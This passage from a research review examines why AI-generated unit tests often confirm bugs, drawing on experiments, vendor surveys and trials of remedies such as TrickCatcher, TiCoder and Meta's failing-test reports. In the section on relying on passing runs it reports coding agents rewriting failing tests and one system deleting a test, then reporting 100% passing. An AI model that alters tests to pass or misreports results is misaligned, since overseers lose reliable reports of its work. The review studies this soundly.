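All four experiments gave people some description of the intended behaviour. People need one to tell that `fee(50) == 5` is wrong, but it evidently isn't enough. The experiments differ more in where the expected results came from and whether the tests had already passed.

| Experiment | Source of the expected result | State of the tests when people first saw them |
|---|---|---|
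| Kaufman and colleagues | A language model | No test run shown |
| Honfi and Micskei | The faulty code | Passing |
| Fraser and colleagues | The faulty code, until someone edited it | Passing, apart from the `DocType` mistake |
| Ramler and colleagues | The participant and a language model, without the source code | Not yet run |

The students in the study by Ramler and colleagues had the library's documentation and a compiled version they could run, but not its source code. They couldn't paste a faulty method into ChatGPT, so the model had to rely on the documentation and general knowledge of lists and sets. Konstantinou and colleagues found that models detect the most faults under a similar condition, when they write tests from the description alone.

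The students also had to submit a failing test for every defect. A failing test gave them a reason to check the documentation to see whether the test or the code was wrong. EvoSuite's users had no such signal because bug-confirming tests and correct tests both passed, so they had to question every assertion.

The students in the 2017 study needed about two minutes to check each test. At that speed, checking the 59 tests that an average participant wrote with a language model would take almost two hours, twice as long as the whole session.

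These differences occurred together, so the experiments can't separate their effects. Language models are also much better than EvoSuite at inferring what a program is for, which could alone explain some of the gain. A fairer test would give two groups the same model and the same faulty library but let only one group see the source code.

### Does a passing result raise trust by itself?

None of these experiments varied whether people saw a passing result, so it is unclear how much seeing "all tests passed" changes a programmer's opinion of the same code and tests.

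Experiments on trust in code review have instead varied the amount of explanation or the patch's priority. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports that the amount of explanation affected developers' trust in an AI reviewer and how often they agreed with it, but in different ways. More explanation may have led them to question its recommendations more often. In *An Eye for Trust* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with 37 participants, a patch's priority changed how developers reviewed it and what they thought of its quality, but not whether they chose to reuse it.

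Both results are reasons to measure trust separately from acceptance. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) criticises studies that equate the two, and points out that many developers use AI assistants whose accuracy they distrust. Developers' reports of their own habits can't replace an experiment.

A suitable experiment would show programmers correct and faulty functions with their generated tests, and tell only half the programmers that the tests had passed. The message would help if it led them to accept more correct functions but not more faulty ones. If acceptance of both rose equally, the message would have increased their confidence without improving their judgement. The second outcome seems more likely for bug-confirming tests, since they pass because of the fault.

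The experiments may also overstate how well people review tests in ordinary work. All of them asked participants to look for mistakes, and most participants had an hour with little else to do. A programmer who has just received a finished feature and passing tests hasn't been asked to do this, and may not open the test file.

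## What surveys, interviews and cases say about relying on passing tests

Most evidence on what programmers do at work comes from surveys, many of them from companies that sell tools for testing or reviewing code. These companies benefit if customers believe that code is checked too little.

### How many developers generate tests with AI

Cawley (2026), in *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, reported on the technology site TechRadar that verification "has not kept pace" with the change. The study behind the article is probably a survey that TestMu AI, which sells AI-based testing tools, had announced eight days earlier. TestMu AI's *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026) gives the survey's main result in its title. That wording covers teams that did this once as well as teams that do it daily. Programmers also merge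 colleagues' code without understanding all of it, so the result is hard to interpret without a similar figure for code written by colleagues.

In the Chinese version of the announcement, TestMu AI (2026) adds that AI writes more than half of the production code in 40% of teams, and that only 41% of teams run automated checks on AI-written code before merging it. Unit tests are one kind of automated check, so the share of teams that automatically run tests before merging may be even lower. If the 41% figure is right, many teams don't run automated tests before merging, so they can't be relying on them too much at that stage.

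Sonar, which sells software that checks code for problems, surveyed 1,149 developers for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Of these, 75% used AI to generate tests, and 59% rated it very or extremely effective for that purpose. A developer could give that rating because the tests found bugs, or because they appeared quickly and raised coverage. Sonar recruited partly from its own user community, according to its *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*, so the respondents may care more than most developers about code quality.

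The consulting firm BCG (2025) got a very different figure when it surveyed about 500 senior technology executives in November 2025. Fewer than 10% said they deployed generative AI tools for testing and quality assurance. Both results can be true, because a developer who asks a chatbot for a few tests is using AI to generate tests even if the company hasn't deployed a tool for that purpose.

*Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) examined 335 GitHub repositories whose owners describe them as "vibe-coded". Vibe coding means building software by telling an AI tool what result is wanted, often without fully understanding the code. The study found tests in 52.8% of these projects, compared with about 90% of popular GitHub projects. Popular projects are a demanding comparison because many have more contributors and users.

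The share of projects with tests rose from 42.9% in 2025 to 57.4% in 2026, and reached 72.2% late in the year. Projects with tests often had them in the first commit. An AI assistant probably wrote many of these tests along with the code, but Hora and colleagues checked only whether tests were present, not who wrote them or whether their expected results were right.

### How developers say they check AI-written code

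Sonar also reports that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code, but that only 48% always verify it before committing it. The other 52% includes developers who verify nine changes out of ten, so the figure doesn't mean that half of developers skip checking. Developers can also truthfully say they verified the code if they only ran the assistant's tests and saw them pass.

The level of distrust depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. *Balancing AI tensions*, from Google's software delivery research programme, DORA, reports that 30% of people in DORA's 2025 survey had little or no trust in AI-generated code. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) reports that about 46% said they distrusted it in the 2025 survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow. Sonar's figure of 96% is much higher because it includes everyone with any reservation, and most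 careful programmers would have some reservation about a colleague's code too.

A survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, comes closest to measuring whether people rely on passing tests. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Of the 377 respondents in the US and Europe, 325 finished. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Only 11%, about 40 people, said they were mostly checking that the code runs and passes its tests.

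That 11% may underestimate reliance on tests, partly because few people like to admit to a superficial review. Another 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail. Such a reviewer could know that the shipping function gives free delivery on large orders and still overlook `>` where the shop's rule needs `>=`. The reviewer relies on the tests for that detail without realizing it.

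In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. In 74% of responses, a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. That check guards against false alarms but not against bugs the tool misses, and a missed bug is the more likely result if the writer and the reviewer share a misunderstanding.

In a study by the company Flux, reported by LeadDev, 35% of 309 engineering leaders and practitioners said they hold back AI-generated code because they can't assess its risk.

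None of these answers shows whether anyone read the tests. A respondent who says "I review all AI code" may have read both the function and its tests, or only the function. Records of which files reviewers open, and for how long, would be better evidence than their own accounts, but they still wouldn't show whether a reviewer compared `fee(50) == 5` with the shop's rule.

#### Reports of harm

Surveys are even weaker evidence of how much harm relying on tests does. Sauce Labs, which sells testing services, reported in *The Enterprise AI Code Verification Crisis* (2026) that 80% of 400 US executives and engineering leaders had traced an incident to AI-generated code. But AI had generated more than a tenth of the production code in 83% of the organisations, and an organisation with that much code from any source will probably trace an incident to it at some point. TestMu AI found that 44% of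 teams see more defects reaching production, but teams that ship more code can have more defects without getting worse at catching them.

Linking such an incident to generated tests requires knowing whether the faulty code had tests, whether they passed, and whether someone approved the code because they passed. Many companies don't even track how many defects escape to production. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organisations do, compared with 30% who said theirs track AI token use.

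### Accounts of vibe coding

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe reviewed what practitioners had written about vibe coding in blogs, forums and news articles. They started with 154 sources, kept 101, and extracted 518 quotes, of which 132 concern checking. They sorted these into seven themes:

| How people checked the code | Quotes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped structured testing and review | 48 | 36% |
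| Tested or edited it by hand | 38 | 29% |
| Trusted it without checking | 24 | 18% |
| Left the checking to the AI tool | 13 | 10% |
| Gave errors back to the tool instead of debugging | 6 | 5% |
| Ran it and took success as proof | 2 | 2% |
| Tried to check it but couldn't | 1 | 1% |

These are percentages of quotes, not people. One article can supply several quotes, and some come from journalists or commentators who aren't describing their own work. For example, the researchers counted the general remark "Businesses often trust AI-generated code uncritically" as trust without checking.

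The choice of sources also makes careless checking look more common. Fawzy and colleagues searched for behaviour such as accepting code with minimal testing, and they excluded accounts in which experienced developers supervised the AI critically and didn't skip any checks. These criteria are reasonable for a study of vibe coding, which they define partly by minimal review, but they mean that the 36% can't be an estimate of how many developers skip testing. The paper also mistakes a share of quotes for a share of developers when it says that 29% of experienced developers usually adjust the code or add tests.

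The 13 quotes about leaving the checking to the AI tool are closest to the problem of generated tests. One source warned that people were fixing errors with the same models that had introduced them, which gave "a false sense of security". The themes don't separate generated tests from other AI checking, such as asking the model to look over its own code. In most of the other quotes about careless checking, people had no tests to rely on, or accepted the program because it ran.

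A later review, *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), notes that Fawzy and colleagues used no peer-reviewed evidence and measured outcomes only through people's perceptions. It also found that, of four earlier reviews, only theirs had a documented protocol and public materials for repeating the work.

Two studies cited by Fawzy and colleagues suggest that experience affects how carefully developers check AI-written code. Barke and colleagues found that experienced developers generally tested it carefully, while Ferino and colleagues found that many junior developers accepted Copilot's suggestions without fully understanding them. Neither finding is about generated tests. The ten developers Kaufman and colleagues interviewed did judge generated assertions, but they did so for researchers rather than as part of their jobs.

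Engineers in DORA's study named the effort of verification as a drawback of all ten uses of AI it covers, from generating code to learning. They probably do some verification, since they would otherwise have little reason to complain about it. The effort involved also suggests why a quick check, such as a passing test run, would be attractive.

### Why a passing run may stand in for checking

There are several plausible explanations for why a programmer might accept a passing run as verification. The evidence for them is uneven.

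The growth in the amount of code is well documented. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that the company Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers as their teams adopted more AI. They merged considerably more changes, and code churn, a measure of how much code people rewrite or delete, rose by 861%. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports a smaller study of more than 500 developers by the company Multitudes, in which engineers merged 27.2% more pull requests. Both results come from records of the work rather than from memory, but other changes at the same companies could have contributed.

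Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that nobody can read all this code line by line, "so people skim". Gill's company sells a product for this situation. Kerner also reports that 38% of respondents said review had slowed since they adopted AI, while 25% said it had sped up. If most reviewers simply approved whatever passed its tests, more respondents would probably have reported faster review than slower. So the volume of code is documented, but its effect on how much people rely on tests is mainly inferred.

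Survey respondents also describe pressure to release quickly. ITPro's *Enterprises are shipping huge volumes of untested AI generated code* reports that 60% of organisations in a survey by the testing company Tricentis had shipped untested code. Some 32% did so knowingly, mainly because leaders put speed ahead of quality, and 30% blamed the volume of AI-generated code. The survey had more than 2,500 respondents, from chief executives to developers, according to Digital IT News' *Tricentis 2026 Quality Transformation Report Released*. In the Sauce Labs survey, 66% had compromised on testing to meet a deadline.

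These figures concern missing tests, which AI could easily generate. A team under pressure could go from no tests to hundreds in an afternoon, and its code would no longer count as untested. Whether the team would learn more about its bugs depends on where the tests' expected results came from. The surveys don't track teams through such a change.

Many projects have merge rules that block a change unless its tests pass, and some also require a minimum coverage. These rules may encourage people to look less closely at the code, but that is only a proposal. When a person had to write the tests, meeting a coverage rule meant spending time on the code's behaviour. An assistant can now satisfy the same rule with `fee(80) == 0` and `fee(50) == 5`, which run every line of the shipping function and confirm its bug. Some companies have also removed the reviewer from part of the process. Gill says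 most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes ship without human review.

Programmers can also rely on an assistant's own report instead of checking the tests themselves. In *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?* (2026), Zilberfeld, a software tester and trainer, describes agents that declare a failing test wrong and rewrite it, seven times during a single build. Zilberfeld admits to not reading everything an agent logs and to going by the end result: "Tests passing? Cool." One of the agent's tests was meant to recreate a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of two operations, but it never ran the two against each other. This is one person's account, but together with the system in Lee's study that deleted a test and then reported that 100% of tests passed, it shows that a good report can hide a discarded or useless test. It is unknown how many programmers act on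 such reports without looking further.

The last explanation, habit, is only a proposal. When colleagues wrote tests by hand, a reviewer could infer from a passing test that the code returned a certain result and that a person had thought about what the result should be. A passing generated test looks the same, but the reviewer can infer only that the code returned that result. Zilberfeld says testers spent years urging developers to write tests because the testers took tests as proof that someone had checked the code. No study has compared programmers who learned to trust tests in this way with programmers who didn't.

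Checking the intended behaviour also takes work. Atlassian's *The Agentic Pivot* describes how a reviewer has to piece together requirements from a ticket, standards from separate documents and important decisions from a chat thread. A reviewer who wonders whether an order of exactly 50 ships free could search all of these, but it is much quicker to look in the test file, which has the wrong answer.

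### Cases outside the laboratory

A second article, *Why AI Unit Tests Pass But Code Is Broken* (Zilberfeld, 2026), shows the code and a generated test for a function that checks whether a credit card has expired. Cards are valid until the end of the month printed on them, but the function checks `date(exp_year, exp_month, 1) < today`, so it rejects a card from the second day of that month. For a card marked 09/26, the assistant's test asserts `is_expired(9, 2026, date(2026, 9, 16)) is True`. The card should still work on 16 September 2026, so this test confirms the bug. Another generated test, for a card that expired a year earlier, is correct and also passes. Zilberfeld thinks a person reading the code might have caught the mistake.

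The example is very clear, and a model should know the rule about expiry dates, which is common knowledge. But it's a teaching example, and no real customer had a card refused because of it.

In the best-documented case from real use, which Qi and colleagues examined, an agent added a faster search to a Java library. The project merged the code and then had to fix a bug in it. The agent's tests missed the bug, but they didn't assert a wrong result. The Morse code error in SymPy reached users, but researchers generated tests for it only years later, as an experiment.

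None of these surveys, reviews and articles describes a case in which a generated test asserted the wrong result, a person accepted the code because the test passed, and a user then ran into the bug. Such cases may well exist in private projects, but they would be hard to recognise afterwards because a bug report describes what went wrong for the user and seldom mentions the tests. For the shipping function, a convincing record would include the session in which the assistant wrote `fee(50) == 5`, the reviewer's approval, and a complaint from a customer who spent exactly 50 and paid for delivery.

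## Trials of ways to make generated tests more independent

Generated tests can agree with a bug because the model copies from visible code, repeats a misreading, or rewrites the tests until they pass. Most remedies that researchers and companies have tried address only one of these causes. The trials range in size from thousands of faulty programs to two restored bugs.

### Expected results written from requirements

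A model can't copy a fee of 5 from code it hasn't seen. Hiding the code raised fault detection when one model wrote both the code and the tests, but the model also had to choose the test inputs. Two 2026 studies focus on the expected result, so they show how well a model can work it out from a written requirement.

*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, July 2026) used ten past bugs from one Java library in the Defects4J collection. The researchers wrote a requirement in everyday language for each bug, with no code or example results. Five models then each wrote a small program to compute the expected result for any input, and the researchers compared the programs' answers with those of a reference program they had written themselves.

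On average, DeepSeek-V3's answers agreed with the reference on 89% of the tests, Llama 3 70B's on 87% and Qwen3-Coder's on 84%. The smaller Gemma 3n and Mistral 7B reached 71% and 66%. The bugs also differed widely in difficulty. All five models handled a time-zone bug perfectly, but none did well on one that required counting a number's digits to decide how to store it.

These results are probably too favourable, because Ma and Eisty wrote each requirement after reading the fix. Someone who has just seen `>` change to `>=` in the shipping function will naturally write that an order of exactly 50 ships free, though the request that led to the bug may only have said "free shipping over 50". Ma and Eisty also wrote the reference programs and chose the test inputs, so a mistake in their reading of a fix could affect all three.

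In a September 2026 study, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues set a much harder task. They had five small or older models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write 233,300 programs from the task descriptions of four benchmarks. Some descriptions were deliberately vague or incomplete. They found 73,785 faulty programs, discarded the 59% with faults that many tests would trigger, and kept the hardest remaining fault for each task and model, which left 6,066 faults.

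The models first wrote tests with access to the faulty code. Sets of these tests with high coverage or mutation scores triggered about a third of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%. The researchers then kept the inputs that triggered a fault, removed the assertions, and had the models write new ones from the task description without the code. This gave the models a large advantage, since a programmer without a reference version wouldn't know which inputs to keep.

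Among sets chosen for their mutation score, average detection rose from 1.8% to 8.5%. The best result was for GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, where detection rose from 1.0% to 28.6%. The original tests had triggered 77% of those faults, so the new assertions detected only about 37% of the triggered faults.

Detection didn't change in sets chosen for line or branch coverage. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to replacing only the assertions and keeping the same inputs. That explains why coverage stayed the same, but detection depends on the assertions. These sets triggered about as many faults as the others, so new assertions should have changed at least some of the results. The identical figures may come from how the researchers assembled or counted the sets, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

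The study also defines detection loosely. A test counts if it triggers the fault and its expected result differs from the faulty output. A test that expected a fee of 3 on an order of 50 would count, although neither the faulty nor the corrected function returns 3.

Much of the gap between 89% and 28.6% arises because the two studies measured different things. Ma and Eisty counted correct answers over a range of inputs, including easy ones, and their requirements described the behaviour at issue. Hamidi and colleagues counted faults detected on difficult inputs, using descriptions that models had already failed to follow when writing the code.

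### Auditing tests with coverage and mutation scores

A team could let the model see the code and then use coverage or a mutation score to reject weak tests. Coverage can show that no test reaches a line, and a mutation score can show that the assertions check too little. But neither shows where an expected result came from. The test `fee(50) == 5` even raises the mutation score because it rejects the corrected shipping function.

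Mutation testing also normally starts from tests that all pass on the current code. A correct test such as `fee(50) == 0` fails on the faulty function, so the team would have to remove it before calculating a score.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, a July 2026 replication, checked how well these scores predict whether tests detect real bugs. It covers 8,268 test suites that eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, wrote for 318 Java methods. Two older studies, mainly of human-written tests, had found that both scores are weak predictors of effectiveness once the number of tests is held constant.

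The table shows the correlations with the share of bugs detected. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and correlations below 0.4 count as weak in the study.

| Score and code the model saw | Comparing different models | Comparing sets of tests by one model |
|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage, correct code | 0.86 | Weak, typically below 0.2 |
| Mutation score, correct code | 0.86 | Weak |
| Coverage, faulty code | Weak | Weak |
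| Mutation score, faulty code | Not measured | Not measured |

With correct code, models whose tests scored higher also tended to detect more bugs, so the score could help a team choose a model to write regression tests. The comparison has only 13 data points (eleven models, two of them run in two modes each), so the true correlations could be noticeably higher or lower than 0.86. Among tests written by a single model, the score is little help in identifying which are better at finding bugs.

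The researchers didn't calculate mutation scores for faulty code because the need for passing tests would exclude the ones that expose the bug.

Hamidi and colleagues' study partly fills this gap. For each faulty program, they drew tests at random from a large pool and kept those that raised the set's score on one measure (mutation score, branch coverage or line coverage), until the set scored as high as the whole pool. They repeated this 100 times per fault for each measure. Sets chosen by mutation score detected 1.8% of the faults on average, compared with 2.0% for branch coverage and 1.4% for line coverage. Tests chosen by any of these measures did not trigger many more faults than the same number of tests chosen at random.

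The scores still help find gaps in a set of tests, but they don't make the tests more independent of the code.

### Comparing the code with separately generated programs

A tool can ask a model for several other programs that do the same job, run them all on many inputs and look for disagreements, instead of asking the model for the right answer. This revives the N-version idea but uses the extra programs only as a check.

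TrickCatcher, a tool that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs*, looks for bugs in programs that already pass their tests. It works in three steps:

1. A model receives the program and its specification, looks for bugs and writes repaired versions. The tool discards any version that fails the existing tests.
2. The model writes a script that generates valid inputs. Asking the model for inputs directly worked badly, with about 40% of them breaking the specification's limits.
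3. The tool runs the original and the repaired versions on each input. If any version gives a different output from the original, the tool reports a possible bug. The most common of the differing outputs becomes the expected result.

Suppose the shipping function's existing tests check only orders of 20 and 80, and a model writes three alternative versions. The result for an order of 50 depends on what those versions return:

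| Function under test | Fees from the three alternatives | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, returns 5 | 0, 5, 5 | Reports a bug and expects 0 |
| Faulty, returns 5 | 5, 5, 5 | Discards the input |
| Correct, returns 0 | 0, 0, 5 | Raises a false alarm and expects 5 |

In the first row, a majority vote would have selected the wrong fee. TrickCatcher instead uses the answer from the version that disagrees, since a model given the faulty program may well have copied its mistake into the other two. In the second row, all four programs share the error, so the bug goes undetected. The third row shows the drawback of relying on any version that disagrees.

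Liu and colleagues tested this on 366 human-written and 151 AI-generated programs, all with bugs that the existing tests missed. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and ten alternatives, the tool found 37% of the bugs in the AI-generated programs, and 83% of its reports were correct. With DeepSeek-V3 and five alternatives, it found 44% of the bugs, and 91% of its reports were correct.

The researchers also tested changes to one part of the tool at a time on the human-written C++ programs. In a simpler version of the tool, replacing the majority vote with the dissenting output raised the share of bugs found from 16% to 22% and the share of correct reports from 48% to 59%. This supports the view that shared errors were causing the vote to fail.

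In another comparison, the model found 26% of the bugs when it wrote its alternatives from the specification alone and 29% when it could see the faulty program. However, more of its reports were correct without the program (76% against 70%). Seeing a mostly working program probably helped the model with hard tasks but also passed on some errors. On these results, a team that prefers more independent alternatives would find only slightly fewer bugs.

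An incorrect alternative can still help expose a bug if it behaves differently from the original on the input that triggers the bug. On the AI-generated programs, 15% of the alternatives that helped expose a bug were faulty on other inputs.

These detection figures come only from faulty programs, so a smaller share of reports would be correct in a project where most code works. On correct programs, the average number of false alarms rose from 2.6 with two alternative versions to 5.0 with ten, because each added version could be wrong and produce a different output.

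*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) later found that its method of generating tests was more accurate than an adapted version of TrickCatcher on 209 model-written programs. The adapted version started from a correct solution, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well either method avoids confirming bugs in faulty code.

Shared errors remain the main limit on finding bugs by comparing programs. In the repeat of the radar experiment with coding agents, programs written by different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same inputs. A tool that compares those programs would find no disagreement on those inputs and would miss the errors.

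### Reporting a failing test as a possible bug

Tools that repair or discard failing tests lose evidence that a programmer could use. An alternative is to have a person judge whether the failure reveals a bug. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* calls any test that fails on a proposed change a "weak" catch, and one whose failure reveals a real bug a "strong" catch. The difficulty is identifying the strong catches without overwhelming engineers with false alarms.

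Becker and colleagues tried two ways of writing such tests at Meta, starting in September 2025. In the simpler one, a model assumes that the change is faulty and looks for a test that passes on the old code and fails on the new. In the other, the model reads the change with its title and summary, infers what the programmer intended, and lists ways the change could go wrong. For each risk, the system builds a mutant of the old code, writes a test to detect the mutant, and runs that test on the actual change.

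If an engineer is adding express delivery to a correct shipping function, one listed risk might be an accidental change to the standard fee. The model would copy the old code, add that mistake, and write `fee(50) == 0` to catch it. If the engineer's new code also changes `>=` to `>`, the test fails.

Of the tests written from the inferred intention, 6.4% passed on the old code and failed on the new code, compared with 2.5% for the simpler method and 0.8% to 2.0% for tests written without seeing the change. Most of these failing tests were still false alarms, because such a failure often means that the change worked as planned.

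Meta used two kinds of filter to reduce the number of test failures that people had to read. The first used rules to detect signs of a bad test, such as a broken mock or a requirement that a function be called an exact number of times, and suspicious results, such as a true value becoming false after a change meant only to reorganise code. The second used Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to assess whether each failure was an unexpected bug.

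In a review of 600 failures, discarding the ones the model judges scored lowest cut the human workload by about 70%. The judges were right more than 98% of the time when they dismissed a failure, but Becker and colleagues consider this unimpressive because nearly all the failures were false alarms. They believe the filter lost no real bugs, though they didn't measure this separately.

Only eight of the 41 reports were confirmed, so about 80% were false alarms, even after people had selected the most promising ones. Sending reports automatically could raise the false-alarm rate. Of the four confirmed problems that weren't severe, two led engineers to add protective code and two ended with the author abandoning the change.

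The high rate was tolerable partly because engineers first received a short chat message describing the changed behaviour, without any test code. For the shipping function, the message might read, "Shipping for an order of 50 used to be free and now costs 5. Is this expected?" Someone who knows the shop's rule can answer in seconds. Checking a change in the order of items in a large data structure could take far longer, so Meta gave such reports lower priority.

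This approach removes the pressure to make every test pass, but it relies on the old code and the developer who made the change for correct results. If the old code already charged 5, no test would fail. If the developer believes that only orders above 50 ship free, the developer will confirm the wrong fee. The trial also doesn't show what share of the bugs in these changes the system found, because nobody had a complete list.

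*From Implemented to Expected Behaviors* (2025) addresses the opposite case, in which a wrong assertion passes. Its tool, LLMProphet, gives a model examples of automatically generated regression tests and prompts it to identify assertions that don't fit the expected behaviour, without showing it the source code. The published findings are preliminary. The idea could help with existing tests, although a model would be unlikely to flag `fee(50) == 5` without information about the shop.

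### Asking people to approve examples first

A requirement such as "free shipping over 50" leaves it unclear whether an order of exactly 50 qualifies, and a single example can settle it. TiCoder, a workflow first described in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), asks the programmer about such examples before showing any code. A model writes several candidate programs and possible tests. The programmer marks a test as right or wrong, and the tool removes the candidates that contradict the answer.

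To save effort, the tool asks about the test that divides the candidates most evenly. If *p* candidates pass a test and *f* fail it, the test's score is

min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*)

Suppose there are five candidates for the shipping function, three with `>` and two with `>=`. All five pass `fee(80) == 0`, so that test scores 0. The test `fee(50) == 5` passes on the first three and fails on the other two, so it scores 2/3 and the tool asks about it. A programmer who knows the rule rejects the test, and the tool discards the three faulty candidates.

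But if all five candidates use `>`, `fee(50) == 5` also scores 0, so its score doesn't put it ahead of any other test. Like TrickCatcher, TiCoder finds a misreading most easily when the model doesn't make it every time.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried the workflow with 15 programmers from Microsoft and universities. Each programmer did three short Python tasks, and in each task had to find the one correct program among five. The other four were faulty versions written by GPT-3.5-turbo. Each programmer did one task with no example questions, one with two tests to mark as right or wrong, and one with two inputs for which they had to supply the output.

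| Average result | No examples | Judging tests | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Time per task | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Of the improvements from judging tests and supplying outputs, only the first is statistically significant. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the reported mental load. The differences in time could be due to chance.

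Part of the improvement comes from having fewer programs to choose between. The researchers chose tests that would remove one or two of the five programs, so a programmer who answered correctly and then guessed would have a 25% to 33% chance of picking the right one, up from 20%. The gain was larger than this would explain, and having an example to think about may also have helped. Participants without examples found it harder to ask about an unclear task until they had made up an example themselves.

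People also made mistakes with the examples. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who saw the correct answer, 0, accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves gave 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that a programmer might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. After such a mistake, the tool deletes every correct program. The researchers recommend letting people skip a question they are unsure about.

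The paper also reports larger gains with simulated users who always answer correctly. With one right-or-wrong question, GPT-4-32k's success rate on the MBPP problems rose from 67% to 82%, and four more questions added only another 2 points. The abstract gives an average gain of 46 points after five questions across all models and both benchmarks, but the 14 results in the paper's table average 34 points even in the more favourable condition, where the simulated user supplies correct outputs. Both averages are upper limits for real people, who sometimes answer incorrectly.

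Approving examples is a different task from judging general assertions, where programmers accepted half of the wrong ones. Programmers approving examples see a specific input and output before they have code to defend, and they know their answer will affect what the tool produces. No trial has compared the two tasks with the same programmers, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. The method also works best for small functions whose results a person can check quickly. A test with a database and several stand-ins would be much harder to check.

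### Running the tests on known past bugs

A programmer testing new code has no corrected version to judge the tests against, but a project's history often contains both faulty and corrected code. Putting a fixed bug back into the code gives a faulty version, and the current code serves as the corrected one.

The vendor article *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing* describes an August 2026 trial in which a team tried to restore fixed bugs in the vendor's own product. The team reviewed more than 200 fixed bugs and shortlisted 15, but could restore only two cleanly enough to use. About half of the bugs they tried to restore made no visible difference, often presumably because later code had made the old fix unnecessary.

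A mid-tier model, which the article doesn't name, then wrote tests under four conditions. It either could or couldn't read the source code, and it received either detailed test specifications or one-line criteria. One bug broke two required behaviours and the other broke one.

| What the model received | Hard bug: behaviours caught | Easy bug: behaviours caught |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and detailed specifications | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
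| Source code and one-line criteria | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Detailed specifications only | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| One-line criteria only | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

Only tests written by a model that had read the code caught the hard bug. The bug appeared only in an unusual internal state, which the tests had to create directly. This fits the earlier finding that seeing the code can help a model choose an input that triggers a fault. The model may also copy the expected result from the code, but here the criteria fixed that result in advance. The tests did equally well when the model had read the faulty version.

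The detailed specifications did worse on this bug partly because they directed the tests to a machine-readable output that the bug didn't affect. Four separate sessions followed that instruction and missed the bug. So even a specification written separately from the code can cause separate sessions to make the same mistake. The tests from source code and detailed specifications also found two real bugs that nobody had planted, so the table alone understates their value.

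The vendor also tested how a model responds when a test fails on faulty code. It told the model to reach a justified verdict and allowed it to leave the test failing if the product was wrong. The model left nine tests failing. Eight detected a restored bug, and the other had found a real bug that the vendor hadn't planted. Across 14 sessions in which the model could have changed a test merely to make it pass, the team saw no such change and no bug-confirming tests. This is encouraging evidence that instructions can reduce harmful test repair, but the trial had no comparison without them.

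The trial covered two requirements and one product, with one run per condition, so it can't show which way of writing tests is better in general. The vendor acknowledges this. The procedure is more useful than the scores because any team can repeat it on its own code.

A simpler version uses the bug being fixed, so nobody has to search through old ones. When a programmer fixes the shipping function, the faulty code is still on the project's main branch. The new test should fail there with a message that shows the wrong fee. A timeout or a missing file would also make the test fail, but it wouldn't show that the test can detect the bug.

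Past bugs are a limited sample of future ones. A set of tests can catch every restored bug and still accept a new bug as correct behavior, because nobody has a correct version of the new code yet. Checking tests against restored bugs works best for comparing models, prompts and tools before a team relies on them.

### The remedies compared

The results in this table come from different tasks and measures, so they don't rank the remedies.

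| Remedy | Cause of agreement it removes | Main cost | Best measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write expected results from requirements | Copying from the code | Clear requirements that cover the difficult cases | GPT-5-mini's detection of hard faults on one benchmark rose from 1.0% to 28.6% (Hamidi and colleagues) |
| Audit with coverage or mutation scores | None | Computing time, especially for mutants | A correlation of 0.86 with bug detection, but only between models and on correct code |
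| Compare with separately generated programs | Copying and misreading, if at least one program avoids the error | Extra programs and false alarms | 44% of bugs found, with 91% of reports correct (Liu and colleagues) |
| Report failing tests to a person | Filtering and repair | Engineers' time, with about 80% of reports false alarms | Eight bugs confirmed from 41 reports, four of them severe (Becker and colleagues) |
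| Have people approve examples | Misreading, if an example covers the unclear case | A person's attention for each function | 84% of tasks correct, compared with 40% without examples (Fakhoury and colleagues) |
| Run tests on past bugs and their fixes | None directly, but it exposes tests that miss or confirm those bugs | Finding and restoring usable bugs | One of four conditions caught both effects of a hard bug |
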